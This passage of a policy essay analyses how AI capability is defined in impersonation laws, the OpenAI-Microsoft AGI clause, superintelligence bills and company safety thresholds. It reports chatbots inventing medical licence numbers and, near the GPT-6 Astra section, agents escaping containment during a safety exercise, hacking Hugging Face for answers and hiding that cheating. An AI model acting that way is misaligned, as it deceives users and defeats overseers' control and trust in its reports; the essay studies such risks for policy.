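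States may not need new laws to act against impersonation. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI, a website where users talk to invented characters, under the state's ordinary law on practising medicine without a licence. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) relies on a provision that lets a court stop unlawful practice without proof that anyone was injured. A lawsuit from October 2026 goes beyond impersonation. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure drug. AB 489 would cover that advice only if ChatGPT had also implied that it, or someone behind it, held a licence.

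### Passing for a person

Other rules depend on whether people mistake a machine for a human. California's SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, applies to companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs over many conversations. If a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking they were talking to a human, the operator must clearly disclose that it is artificial. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them the chatbot is artificial even if a reasonable person would not be misled, and repeat the reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation.

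Unlike the Californian law, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires disclosure by default. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" in the circumstances. As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2026 as the starting date for this duty. If a reasonable user would be unsure whether a machine was replying, the European duty applies because the answer isn't obvious, but the Californian duty may not apply because the user hasn't been misled.

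Both rules depend on whether a system resembles a person closely enough to fool someone, not on whether it performs as well as a person, so a weak system can trigger them. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes how a reporter presented symptoms to chatbots playing doctors and asked about their credentials. Chatbots on five websites gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers. Inventing a licence number takes no medical skill, but a false one could easily convince a patient.

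A much stronger system may fall outside both duties. If a program writes a flawless 40-page analysis in ten seconds, nobody will think a person wrote it. Its operator could make it seem more human by slowing it down and adding a few typing errors, but that would make the service worse. The duty in SB 243 may also stop applying to a chatbot that hasn't changed, because fewer people will be misled once most assume that an online assistant is a machine.

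Requiring notice every time would be simpler. A line of text costs an operator almost nothing, so there is little reason to make the duty depend on how a reasonable person would react. New York's professional-advice bill would require notice even for a chatbot that nobody could mistake for a person. A separate New York law for users under 18, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars companies from designing companion chatbots that pretend to be human, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

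### Uneven ability and inhuman harms

The equivalent-conduct test works well for models with uneven abilities because it doesn't require a rule for combining performance on different tasks. If a model can steal $1 billion but can't plan a weekend trip, the test still covers the theft.

The test works less well when a harm has no human equivalent. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model each buy a small, legal amount of the same medicine and together cause a national shortage. A person who made one of those purchases would have done nothing wrong, and no one could have made them all at once. A court could compare the copies with 10,000 people acting together, but then it would have to decide whether the copies had agreed on a plan, and agreement is even harder to establish for models than intent is.

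Large numbers of copies also cause trouble when each act is clearly a crime. If 10,000 copies each steal $200,000, the total is $2 billion, twice the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. But the threshold applies to "a single incident", and a developer could argue that these were 10,000 small ones. The sponsors' June 2026 draft defined catastrophic risk without this limit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Restoring the earlier wording, or counting related acts by copies of one model together, would remove that argument.

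Some conduct that is dangerous in a model isn't a crime when a person does it. An employee who misleads a manager about their work may lose their job but usually hasn't committed a crime. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring may be an early sign of something much worse. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require developers to report such deception as a critical safety incident when it shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

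The test is also hard to use before anything has happened, because there is no act to compare. Regulators need to act before the equivalent of a mass murder, so both frontier laws apply the test to foreseeable risks and require developers above certain compute and financial thresholds to publish plans for managing them. A developer then has to predict whether its model might do something that would be murder if a person did it. Safety testers can look for the abilities and behaviour that would make such an act possible, but the comparison with a person doesn't change what they have to look for.

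## The AGI clause in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

The equivalent-conduct test lets a court avoid judging a system's general ability, but a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, required that judgement. From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft stood to lose valuable rights if OpenAI built AGI. The companies kept rewriting the terms as the money at stake grew.

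| Terms | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Rights to AGI itself |
| 2023, as reported | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI's board | Rights to AGI itself |
| October 2025 | Not stated publicly | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Exclusive rights, research methods and a share of revenue |
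| April 2026 | No test | Nobody | Nothing, since fixed dates apply |

### From mission statement to contract

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its 2018 Charter makes it the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at "most economically valuable work".

That definition is clear enough for a mission statement but not for a contract. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define, and that a system might have to be in use before anyone could tell whether it qualified. "Most" is also ambiguous. If a system outperformed people in jobs that made up 40% of working hours but 55% of wages, it would qualify only if "most" were measured by wages. And because "work" includes plumbing and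 nursing, software without a robot body might never qualify, however well it reasoned.

Fortune (2025) paraphrased the definition of AGI as performing most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" as well as or better than a human. That version leaves out physical work and requires a system only to match humans, so a system could meet it years before meeting the original definition.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 in return for exclusive cloud-computing rights and a commercial licence, according to GeekWire. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), offered to license only "pre-AGI technologies". The 36-page contract became public years later as an exhibit in a lawsuit, and *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that it repeats the definition in OpenAI's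 Charter almost word for word. OpenAI's description of its structure, quoted by Fortune (2024), left it to the board to decide when AGI had been reached and excluded AGI from Microsoft's licences. AGI would therefore have stayed under the control of a nonprofit board instead of passing to Microsoft.

Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause at the time, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information. The clause mattered much more once Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and built products such as its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models.

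OpenAI's board had the formal power to decide whether AGI had been reached, but it was a poor choice of judge because it governed the company that would gain from a finding that it had. Microsoft had no seat on the board. When the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft's leaders heard only 10 to 15 minutes before he did. Microsoft still had an informal say in who joined the new board. Text messages that GeekWire obtained from court filings show its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief rejecting candidates a few days after the dismissal.

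Outsiders could also dispute the definition. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left OpenAI, sued the company in 2024 and described GPT-4 as the world's first AGI, according to Fortune (2024). Hendrycks and colleagues later gave the same model 27% on their scale of general intelligence.

### The $100 billion test

In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a more definite test for AGI. According to the passage Willison quotes, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave to investors.

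The figure came from OpenAI's structure, in which a for-profit company under the nonprofit could pay investors only up to a cap. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, about seven times what it had invested. The profit test therefore tied the end of Microsoft's rights to the point at which OpenAI could pay its investors in full, which is sensible as a commercial bargain.

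The profit-based definition also dealt with the vagueness of the Charter's definition. Accountants can add up profits without choosing which humans to compare a system with, which tasks to set or how to combine the results, so neither company could change the outcome by picking a favourable benchmark.

But profit is a poor measure of ability. A program that only wrote advertisements would pass if it earned $10 billion a year for ten years. A system that could do every job in the economy might never pass if competitors sold equally good systems at cost, or if regulators kept it out of the most lucrative work. Profit also takes time to accumulate. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was a little over $20 billion, so even with no costs it would have needed almost five years at that rate to make $100 billion.

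The words "ability to generate" also undo some of the benefit, because they require a forecast of potential profits rather than an audit of past ones. OpenAI could have argued that a new model would earn $100 billion over the next decade, and Microsoft could have replied that rivals would drive prices down. If OpenAI had won, Microsoft might have lost its rights before receiving the money. A test based on profits already earned would have avoided these problems, although it still wouldn't have shown whether the system matched people.

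### An independent panel

By 2025 the two companies disagreed openly about how close AGI was. According to OODA Loop, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they could soon declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach that benchmark. Microsoft wanted the clause removed and had a strong bargaining position, because OpenAI needed its approval to convert the for-profit company into a more conventional one, and a large investment led by SoftBank depended on that conversion.

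The agreement of 28 October 2025 changed who decides whether AGI has been reached and what happens if it has. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". A verified declaration would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

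The panel protected Microsoft from a premature declaration of AGI, which Fortune reported had been one of its worries. It could not prevent a late declaration, because it had nothing to verify until OpenAI made one. This probably mattered little to Microsoft, which gained from delay, but it would be a serious weakness in a safety rule, since the developer might prefer never to declare AGI.

The Decoder objected that the companies with the most at stake were still deciding whether AGI had been reached. The objection is only partly fair, since a truly independent panel could have refused to confirm it. But the announcement didn't say who would choose the experts, what access they would have to the models or what definition they would apply. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months earlier.

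The new consequence was much less drastic. Under the earlier terms, a single vote by OpenAI's board could have ended Microsoft's access to the most valuable technology it licensed. When so much depends on one yes-or-no answer, both sides have reason to fight over borderline cases, and a jagged profile guarantees many of them. Letting Microsoft keep the models reduced the stakes but gave up the clause's original purpose of keeping AGI out of an investor's hands.

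Under the same agreement, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop its own AGI before any declaration, its models would be subject to thresholds on training compute. Engineers could check these thresholds by counting operations, without a panel.

On 27 February 2026, as OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it has been achieved "remains the same" (OpenAI, 2026). The statement didn't include the definition, so readers who knew both the Charter and the reported profit test couldn't tell whether the panel would use one, the other, or a combination.

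### Dates instead of a definition

Two months later the companies gave up on the test. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April 2026, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and The Verge, a technology news site, reached the same conclusion.

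Fixed dates avoid the problems that the earlier versions tried to fix, because nobody has to define human-level work or choose a neutral judge, and each company can plan for the day its rights change. The total cap keeps the most useful feature of the profit test, a limit on how much Microsoft could receive, but the limit no longer serves as a measure of intelligence.

Using dates is almost certainly an improvement for a commercial contract, but they apply regardless of what the technology can do. If OpenAI built a system in 2028 that outperformed people at most work, Microsoft would have the same licence to it as to any other model. The original clause at least required somebody to decide whether to treat such a system differently.

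### What Brockman said about Astra

On 3 September 2026, a little over four months after the clause ended, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. On whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he said "I think it might be about this model", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This was more hedged than some of the headlines. He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

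*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Greg Brockman as saying that it would be "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI model. In The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), he leaves readers to decide for themselves, then adds, "I think we’re there." Android Authority noted that OpenAI itself didn't officially call Astra AGI.

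Brockman had given a lower estimate during the trial of Musk's lawsuit earlier that year. *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* (2026) quotes his explanation that the models were smart but "not fully connected to the world". Astra's main new feature was its skill at operating a computer as a person does, so he may have thought it supplied much of the missing connection.

OpenAI's evidence at the launch didn't settle whether Astra met the Charter's definition. Astra could fill out a draft tax return and lay out a circuit board. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, it scored 66% with the standard set of tools and 99.9% with a better one. None of these results measures the share of economically valuable work at which Astra outperforms people. Press reports on the launch also disagreed about OpenAI's definition. The Next Web gave it as systems "generally smarter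 than humans", while Forlini wrote that OpenAI had once required them to equal or beat people at all economically valuable work. Astra could easily meet the first definition without meeting the second.

Under the 2019 terms, OpenAI's board could have adopted Brockman's view and excluded Astra from Microsoft's licence. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft would have kept Astra, but an AGI declaration would have ended the revenue share if the panel verified it. Neither company's announcement gives the percentage. If it were 20%, the payments on OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be about $4 billion, so OpenAI would have had a strong reason to declare AGI and Microsoft a strong reason to contest the declaration. By September, Brockman's opinion had no effect on the contract, so nobody had to test it.

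### The promise to stop competing

The Charter contains a second trigger, unrelated to Microsoft. OpenAI was concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would vary from case to case, but OpenAI suggested that a typical condition would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years.

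This promise would take effect before any system reached human level, while there was still time to slow down, but it depends on a forecast. A rival with a 30% chance of success each year would meet the condition, since its chance over two years is 1 − 0.7² = 51%, while a 29% annual chance would give 49.6% and fall short. No forecaster can distinguish between those two rivals, and OpenAI would also have to make the estimate without seeing most of the rival's work.

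OpenAI would also judge whether the rival was safety-conscious enough to deserve its help. Under the AGI clause, OpenAI's board could free the company from an obligation by finding that it had reached AGI. Finding that a rival was close to AGI would instead take OpenAI out of the race, so the company has a strong incentive to conclude that no rival qualifies. The promise to help also doesn't clearly cover two companies that get close at the same time. Even so, in a later post about its plans for AGI, OpenAI cited the promise as one of the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

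*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, the day before the AGI clause ended, does not repeat the Charter's promise. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the Charter in that it includes governments and allows for a pause even if no rival is ahead. But it is an expectation with no triggering condition, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone.

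Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. That is a fair reading of the new principles, although Altman doesn't say they replace the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. He promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why" the company's principles change, but doesn't explain what happened to the commitment to step aside.

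## Bills that define superintelligence by human performance

OpenAI and Microsoft could replace their AGI test with dates because they were only dividing up money and rights. Legislators who want to stop companies from building superintelligence can't rely on dates, since nobody knows when the technology will arrive, so three bills from 2025 and 2026 define it instead. Two compare AI with people, and the third, a British bill, compares it with the armed forces, the police and other parts of the state.

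### Definitions that only guide study

The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced as S. 2938, counts an AI system as superintelligence only if it has all of these characteristics:

- It can operate "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time" in open-ended settings and in pursuit of broad objectives.
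- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks", including those related to decisions, learning and adaptation.
- It could potentially change its own functions in ways that might plausibly defeat human control, which would pose "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

The definition is narrow because it requires all of these together. A system that answered every question better than an expert but acted only when asked would not count. An agent that ran continuously and could rewrite its own code would not count either if it was worse than people at most tasks. The wording on self-modification is looser, since a system needs only the potential to change itself in ways that could plausibly defeat oversight.

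Companies' duties depend on how much computation they use to train a system, not on this definition of superintelligence. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A developer that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Officials would use the definition only to assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and to draw up options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation.

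This division is sensible because a company can count operations to find out whether it has duties, and officials can study a borderline system without first deciding whether it meets the definition. If officials misjudge the system, the result is a mistaken report rather than a prison sentence.

MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent superintelligence, welcomes the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) but objects that it doesn't require disclosure before a company trains a system or uses it internally. That may be slightly too pessimistic, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a large training run. The department could therefore apparently ask for information before training begins, but only if it knew a run was planned. A proposal from Senator Marsha Blackburn contains an evaluation programme with the same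 name, according to her office.

Congress has passed one law that refers to human-level AI. Section 1535 of the US defence act for 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), requires the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials and officers. The committee must write a policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", analyse which technologies could lead there, and assess whether adversaries are pursuing it. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.

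The section defines "innovation ecosystem" and "artificial intelligence", using the 2018 definition for the latter, which includes the phrase "human-like perception", but it doesn't define AGI. An earlier bill, listed in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025), would have put AGI in the committee's name.

The omission does little harm while the committee only makes plans, because it can, and probably should, prepare for several kinds of system. It would matter more if the committee reported that an adversary was close to AGI. Members of Congress wouldn't know whether that meant a system that could do most office work or one that beat people at every task, and might vote for very different budgets depending on which they assumed.

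### From "match" to "exceed" in three weeks

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's definition of superintelligence changed between its announcement and its introduction. In a summary published on 3 September 2026, Sanders and Casar proposed to ban systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release of the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), described systems that "surpass human intelligence". Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the text they introduced on 23 September covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

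The change from "match" to "exceed" matters even if testers can measure performance perfectly. People are already close to perfect at many tasks, such as counting to 20, so no machine can do noticeably better at them. A system that equalled people at those tasks and beat them at all others might still not exceed them at most tasks.

Imperfect measurement widens the difference between a standard of matching people and one of exceeding them. If a system passes a non-inferiority test, an official could reasonably find that it matches people, but the result doesn't show that it exceeds them.

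"Most" also differs from "a broad range" because it requires a list of tasks and a count above half, while "a broad range" requires variety but no particular share. The following hypothetical systems each take a test of 100 tasks.

| Performance compared with people | Match or exceed on most tasks | Exceed on most tasks | Match or exceed across a broad range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better on 45 and equal on 15, spread over every field | Yes | No | Yes |
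| Better on 60, all in mathematics and programming | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Better on 10 and equal on 30, spread over every field | No | No | Arguably |

The summary's wording would cover the system in the last row, which is worse than people at 60 tasks out of 100. The wording as introduced would not, but it would cover the mathematics and programming specialist if the official list contained many such tasks. The phrase "domains or tasks" is also awkward, because if the specialist's 60 tasks belong to two domains out of ten, it beats people at most tasks but in few domains. The prosecution would then count tasks and the defence would count domains.

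Both American bills also leave open whose performance counts as human, and neither definition includes an aggregation rule.

### What "can easily be modified" adds

S. 2938 and the Sanders-Casar summary also cover a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the listed abilities. Stan's description of the introduced text doesn't include this extension. Without it, a developer could avoid the definition by disabling one ability, for example by stopping an agent after an hour so that it never operates for long. The extension would require officials to consider what the system could do after an easy change, such as removing the time limit, connecting a search tool or retraining the model to stop refusing certain requests.

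An easy change can greatly raise a model's score. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a better set of tools, so an official who tested only the standard version would have badly underestimated the model.

But "easily" depends on who is making the change. The company that holds a model's weights can quickly make changes that a customer can't make at all. A model's legal status could also change without its developer doing anything. If an outsider published a much better tool, a previously lawful model could meet the definition of superintelligence. Under S. 2938, that would be useful information for a report. Under a criminal ban, the developer would need time to withdraw the model before any liability began, and a developer that had published the weights couldn't withdraw it.

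### The British comparison with the state

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The definition in ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, covers an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes almost identical wording in its account of the bill as introduced, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

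Like the equivalent-conduct test, this comparison avoids most of the difficulties with human baselines and jagged profiles. It also suits AI's advantages in speed and number, because one can sensibly ask whether 10,000 copies of a model could overwhelm a police force, while it makes little sense to ask whether they perform as well as a person.

The disadvantage is that whether a system qualifies depends on how strong the authorities are. If the police cut their cybercrime staff by half, a system could meet the definition of superintelligence without having changed. The word "circumvent" also sets a low standard, since any successful online fraud gets around the police, so the requirement of serious damage to national security has to exclude the ordinary cases. The draft doesn't make clear whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. A computer virus that adapted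 to its surroundings and shut down the intelligence services' networks might qualify, though hardly anyone would call it intelligent.

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a separate measure that Sobel supports. The measure's definition is more demanding and covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A virus could do the first of these, but probably not all three.

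### Would GPT-6 Astra count?

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Some of the wording arguably covers it already.

| Wording | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Operates autonomously for long periods (S. 2938) | Arguably yes |
| Matches people across most domains or tasks (S. 2938) | Depends on the list and the reference human |
| Could potentially modify itself and defeat control (S. 2938) | Open to dispute |
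| Matches people across a broad range (Sanders-Casar summary) | Very probably |
| Beats people in most domains or tasks (Sanders-Casar bill) | Open to dispute, but harder to show than matching them |
| Can destroy or disempower humanity (Sanders-Casar bill) | Unproven, and hard to test safely |
| Can defeat state authorities and seriously damage security (UK draft) | Depends on how a court reads "circumvent" |
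| Approaches or achieves AGI (section 1535) | "Approaches", almost certainly |

The best evidence of long autonomous operation comes from an incident before Astra's release. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They also tried to hide their cheating. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. If Astra is at least as capable as those agents, it can probably pursue an objective for long periods in an open-ended setting.

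The definition in S. 2938 also requires that a system change its own functions, which is different from getting around restrictions. An agent that edits its own instructions or memory probably meets this requirement. It is less clear whether a model that writes code for training its successor does, since the successor is a different system.

The requirement to match people at learning is also open to dispute. The definition covers what the AI "can enable a device or software" to do, which suggests that officials should count any memory system a developer attaches. On that reading, a model without long-term memory, such as GPT-5, could meet the requirement in a product with a good memory system, even if it might seem to fail on its own.

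The definition in the September summary would have been the most disruptive of these if it had become law unchanged. A jury could easily decide that the tasks OpenAI showed at Astra's launch covered a broad range. Roll Call reports that Casar told reporters the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. That would be hard to reconcile with a ban on any system that merely equalled people across a variety of tasks, and the introduced text fits his aim much better.

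A ban on human-level AI would also reverse the incentive that the Microsoft contract once gave OpenAI to declare AGI. Brockman's remarks about Astra could become evidence against OpenAI, so executives would quickly stop making such remarks.

### Fair notice and the problem of proof

American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so vague that officials can enforce it as they please. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes posed a "serious potential risk" of injury. To apply the clause, judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate how risky it was.

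A ban on AI systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks has a similar weakness, because a court would have to imagine a list of tasks and a typical human before it could decide whether a system was better. But the Court in *Johnson* also accepted that many laws validly apply words like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A superintelligence ban would be more likely to survive a vagueness challenge if it punished only people who knew how capable their system was, or if a regulator published the tasks and score thresholds in advance.

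In *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, a writer who posts on the forum LessWrong as TsviBT asks whether fuzzy definitions of AGI are really a problem, given that the law uses them all the time. A lawyer's reply on the same forum, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), argues that society can survive a wrong verdict on whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive an AGI ban that companies mostly avoided. The essay predicts that such a ban would rely on fines, as the EU's AI Act does, and that companies would work right up to the legal limit and treat the fines as a cost of doing business.

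Sanders, Casar and Sobel have all proposed prison instead, which makes deliberate avoidance much riskier and would keep companies away from a vaguely defined limit. But it also strengthens the fair-notice objection, because courts insist on a clear limit when the penalty is prison.

The essay's main objection is that if a law defines AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction, the ban can't take effect until it is too late. This somewhat overstates the problem with these bills. They ban the ability to disempower humanity or defeat the state, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to wait for a system to do either. But the prosecutor would still have to prove that the system had the ability, which would be hard to do convincingly because the only really convincing demonstration would be a catastrophe.

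Tests of human performance have a milder version of the same problem. A developer can't be sure a model beats people at most tasks until after training and testing it. By then the system the law was meant to prevent already exists, and someone could copy or steal it.

The essay recommends clear limits on precursors, as in nuclear arms control. It cites the limits of 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. For AI, it suggests limits on systems' abilities, such as copying themselves, acquiring resources on a large scale or systematically deceiving people. Developers would be liable for crossing these limits even if they had been careful.

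The comparison with nuclear weapons is helpful, but it makes the AI thresholds seem sounder than they are. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but there is no agreed unit for measuring deception. Some of the nuclear figures are also guidelines for inspections and exports rather than treaty limits. The essay predicts that policymakers will fall back on compute limits because they are easy to measure, and both American bills do use them.

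The Sanders-Casar bill also regulates precursors to superintelligence. The pause on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations would take effect immediately and last until the new department had staff and rules. After that, Stan reports, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. An official could prove a violation from computing records or a missing charter, long before anyone knew whether the finished system outperformed people.

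The ban on "precursor characteristics" such as deception and self-modification is harder to apply. Roll Call's list also includes the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. Almost any chatbot can deceive someone, even if only by bluffing in poker, so a ban based on deception would cover most of the industry. If deception were treated as a warning sign instead, officials could use it to decide which systems to investigate.

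ControlAI's draft goes further. Anyone who worked with reckless disregard for the risk of developing superintelligence would commit an offence. A court would presume a substantial risk if the work had materially improved an AI system's ability to do any of the following without meaningful human direction:

- break into computer systems
- manipulate people into seriously harmful acts
- acquire money or credit on a large enough scale to buy infrastructure and services
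- develop dangerous technologies, such as biological weapons

A new general-purpose model will often be better at hacking than the last one, so this presumption could apply to ordinary progress. Deliberately improving one of these skills would count as facilitating superintelligence, and good intentions would be no defence. A security company that trained a model to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, might be committing a crime. The draft separately bans work on AI that largely automates AI research. Individuals could face life in prison, and companies could face fines of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

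These provisions solve the problem of proof, since a prosecutor would never have to show that a system could defeat the army. In practice, they would replace the definition of superintelligence, because a developer would worry much less about whether its model could overpower the state than about whether an expert would call its improvement at hacking "meaningful".

The sponsors mainly respond that waiting for a better definition is more dangerous than acting on a rough one. Sobel told Parliament that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. Sanders compared the industry to a car racing towards a cliff. Their offices and supporters also point out that developers have accepted the need for some limit. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each said they would stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind. Casar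 argues that no other industry gets to set such limits according to its own tolerance for risk.

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the American bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", Cappelletti reports. The Alliance for Secure AI shares the sponsors' concern but did not endorse the bill, and called for a more measured approach.

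These replies make a good case for acting early, but a developer still can't tell from them which system is illegal. Advance approval comes closer to solving this problem, because an unsure company can ask the department before it trains a model. Congress could strengthen the approval system by allowing prison sentences only for people who trained a large model without approval, or who continued after the department told them to stop. The definition of superintelligence would then guide the department's decisions, as it guides study in S. 2938, and no jury would have to decide what counts as most of human thought.

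Neither ban is likely to pass soon. The American bill would have to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". The British government won't support Sobel's bill but is considering narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

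## Company safety thresholds based on human researchers and experts

Unlike the superintelligence bills, AI companies' safety policies are already in force. They name abilities the companies consider dangerous. For two of these, automating AI research and helping to make weapons, the policies compare a model with human researchers and specialists, or measure how much it helps people.

### How a company threshold works

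To set a safety threshold, a company describes an ability in its policy. Staff then assess whether a model has that ability, and if it does, the policy requires particular safeguards. For instance, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in September 2026 the company judged that Astra had reached its critical threshold for cyberattacks and therefore needed stronger safeguards. Because these thresholds trigger restrictions, failing to detect an ability is usually more dangerous than wrongly finding one.

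Each company writes its own thresholds, runs the tests and announces the results. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision on whether the company has assessed its risks adequately. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders struggle to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The paper also cites a count by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that nine of 12 published policies contain capability thresholds and eight of the 12 set conditions for halting development.

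### From an entry-level researcher to the pace of progress

Automated AI research worries these companies because a model that speeds up work on its successors could bring every other dangerous ability closer. In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for automated research into two levels, which Anthropic (2026) describes. The lower level was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher who worked remotely, so a model could reach it without doing physical work. The higher level was a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", which combines growth in training compute with improvements in algorithms.

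Comparing a model with Anthropic's own junior researchers is harder than it looks, because their job consists of many tasks. A model with a jagged profile might write code better than any recruit and still lose its way in a vague, week-long project. "Fully automate" works like the minimum rule, because one lasting weakness keeps the model below the threshold however much of the work it does. The job also changes, because once models write most of the code, a company will want its junior staff to do other things, and a model would then have to match them at those.

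In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out "is becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, a safeguard that crossing the threshold would have required.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. The version in force in December 2026 is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), there are two ways to meet the research threshold:

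- Substitution: models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
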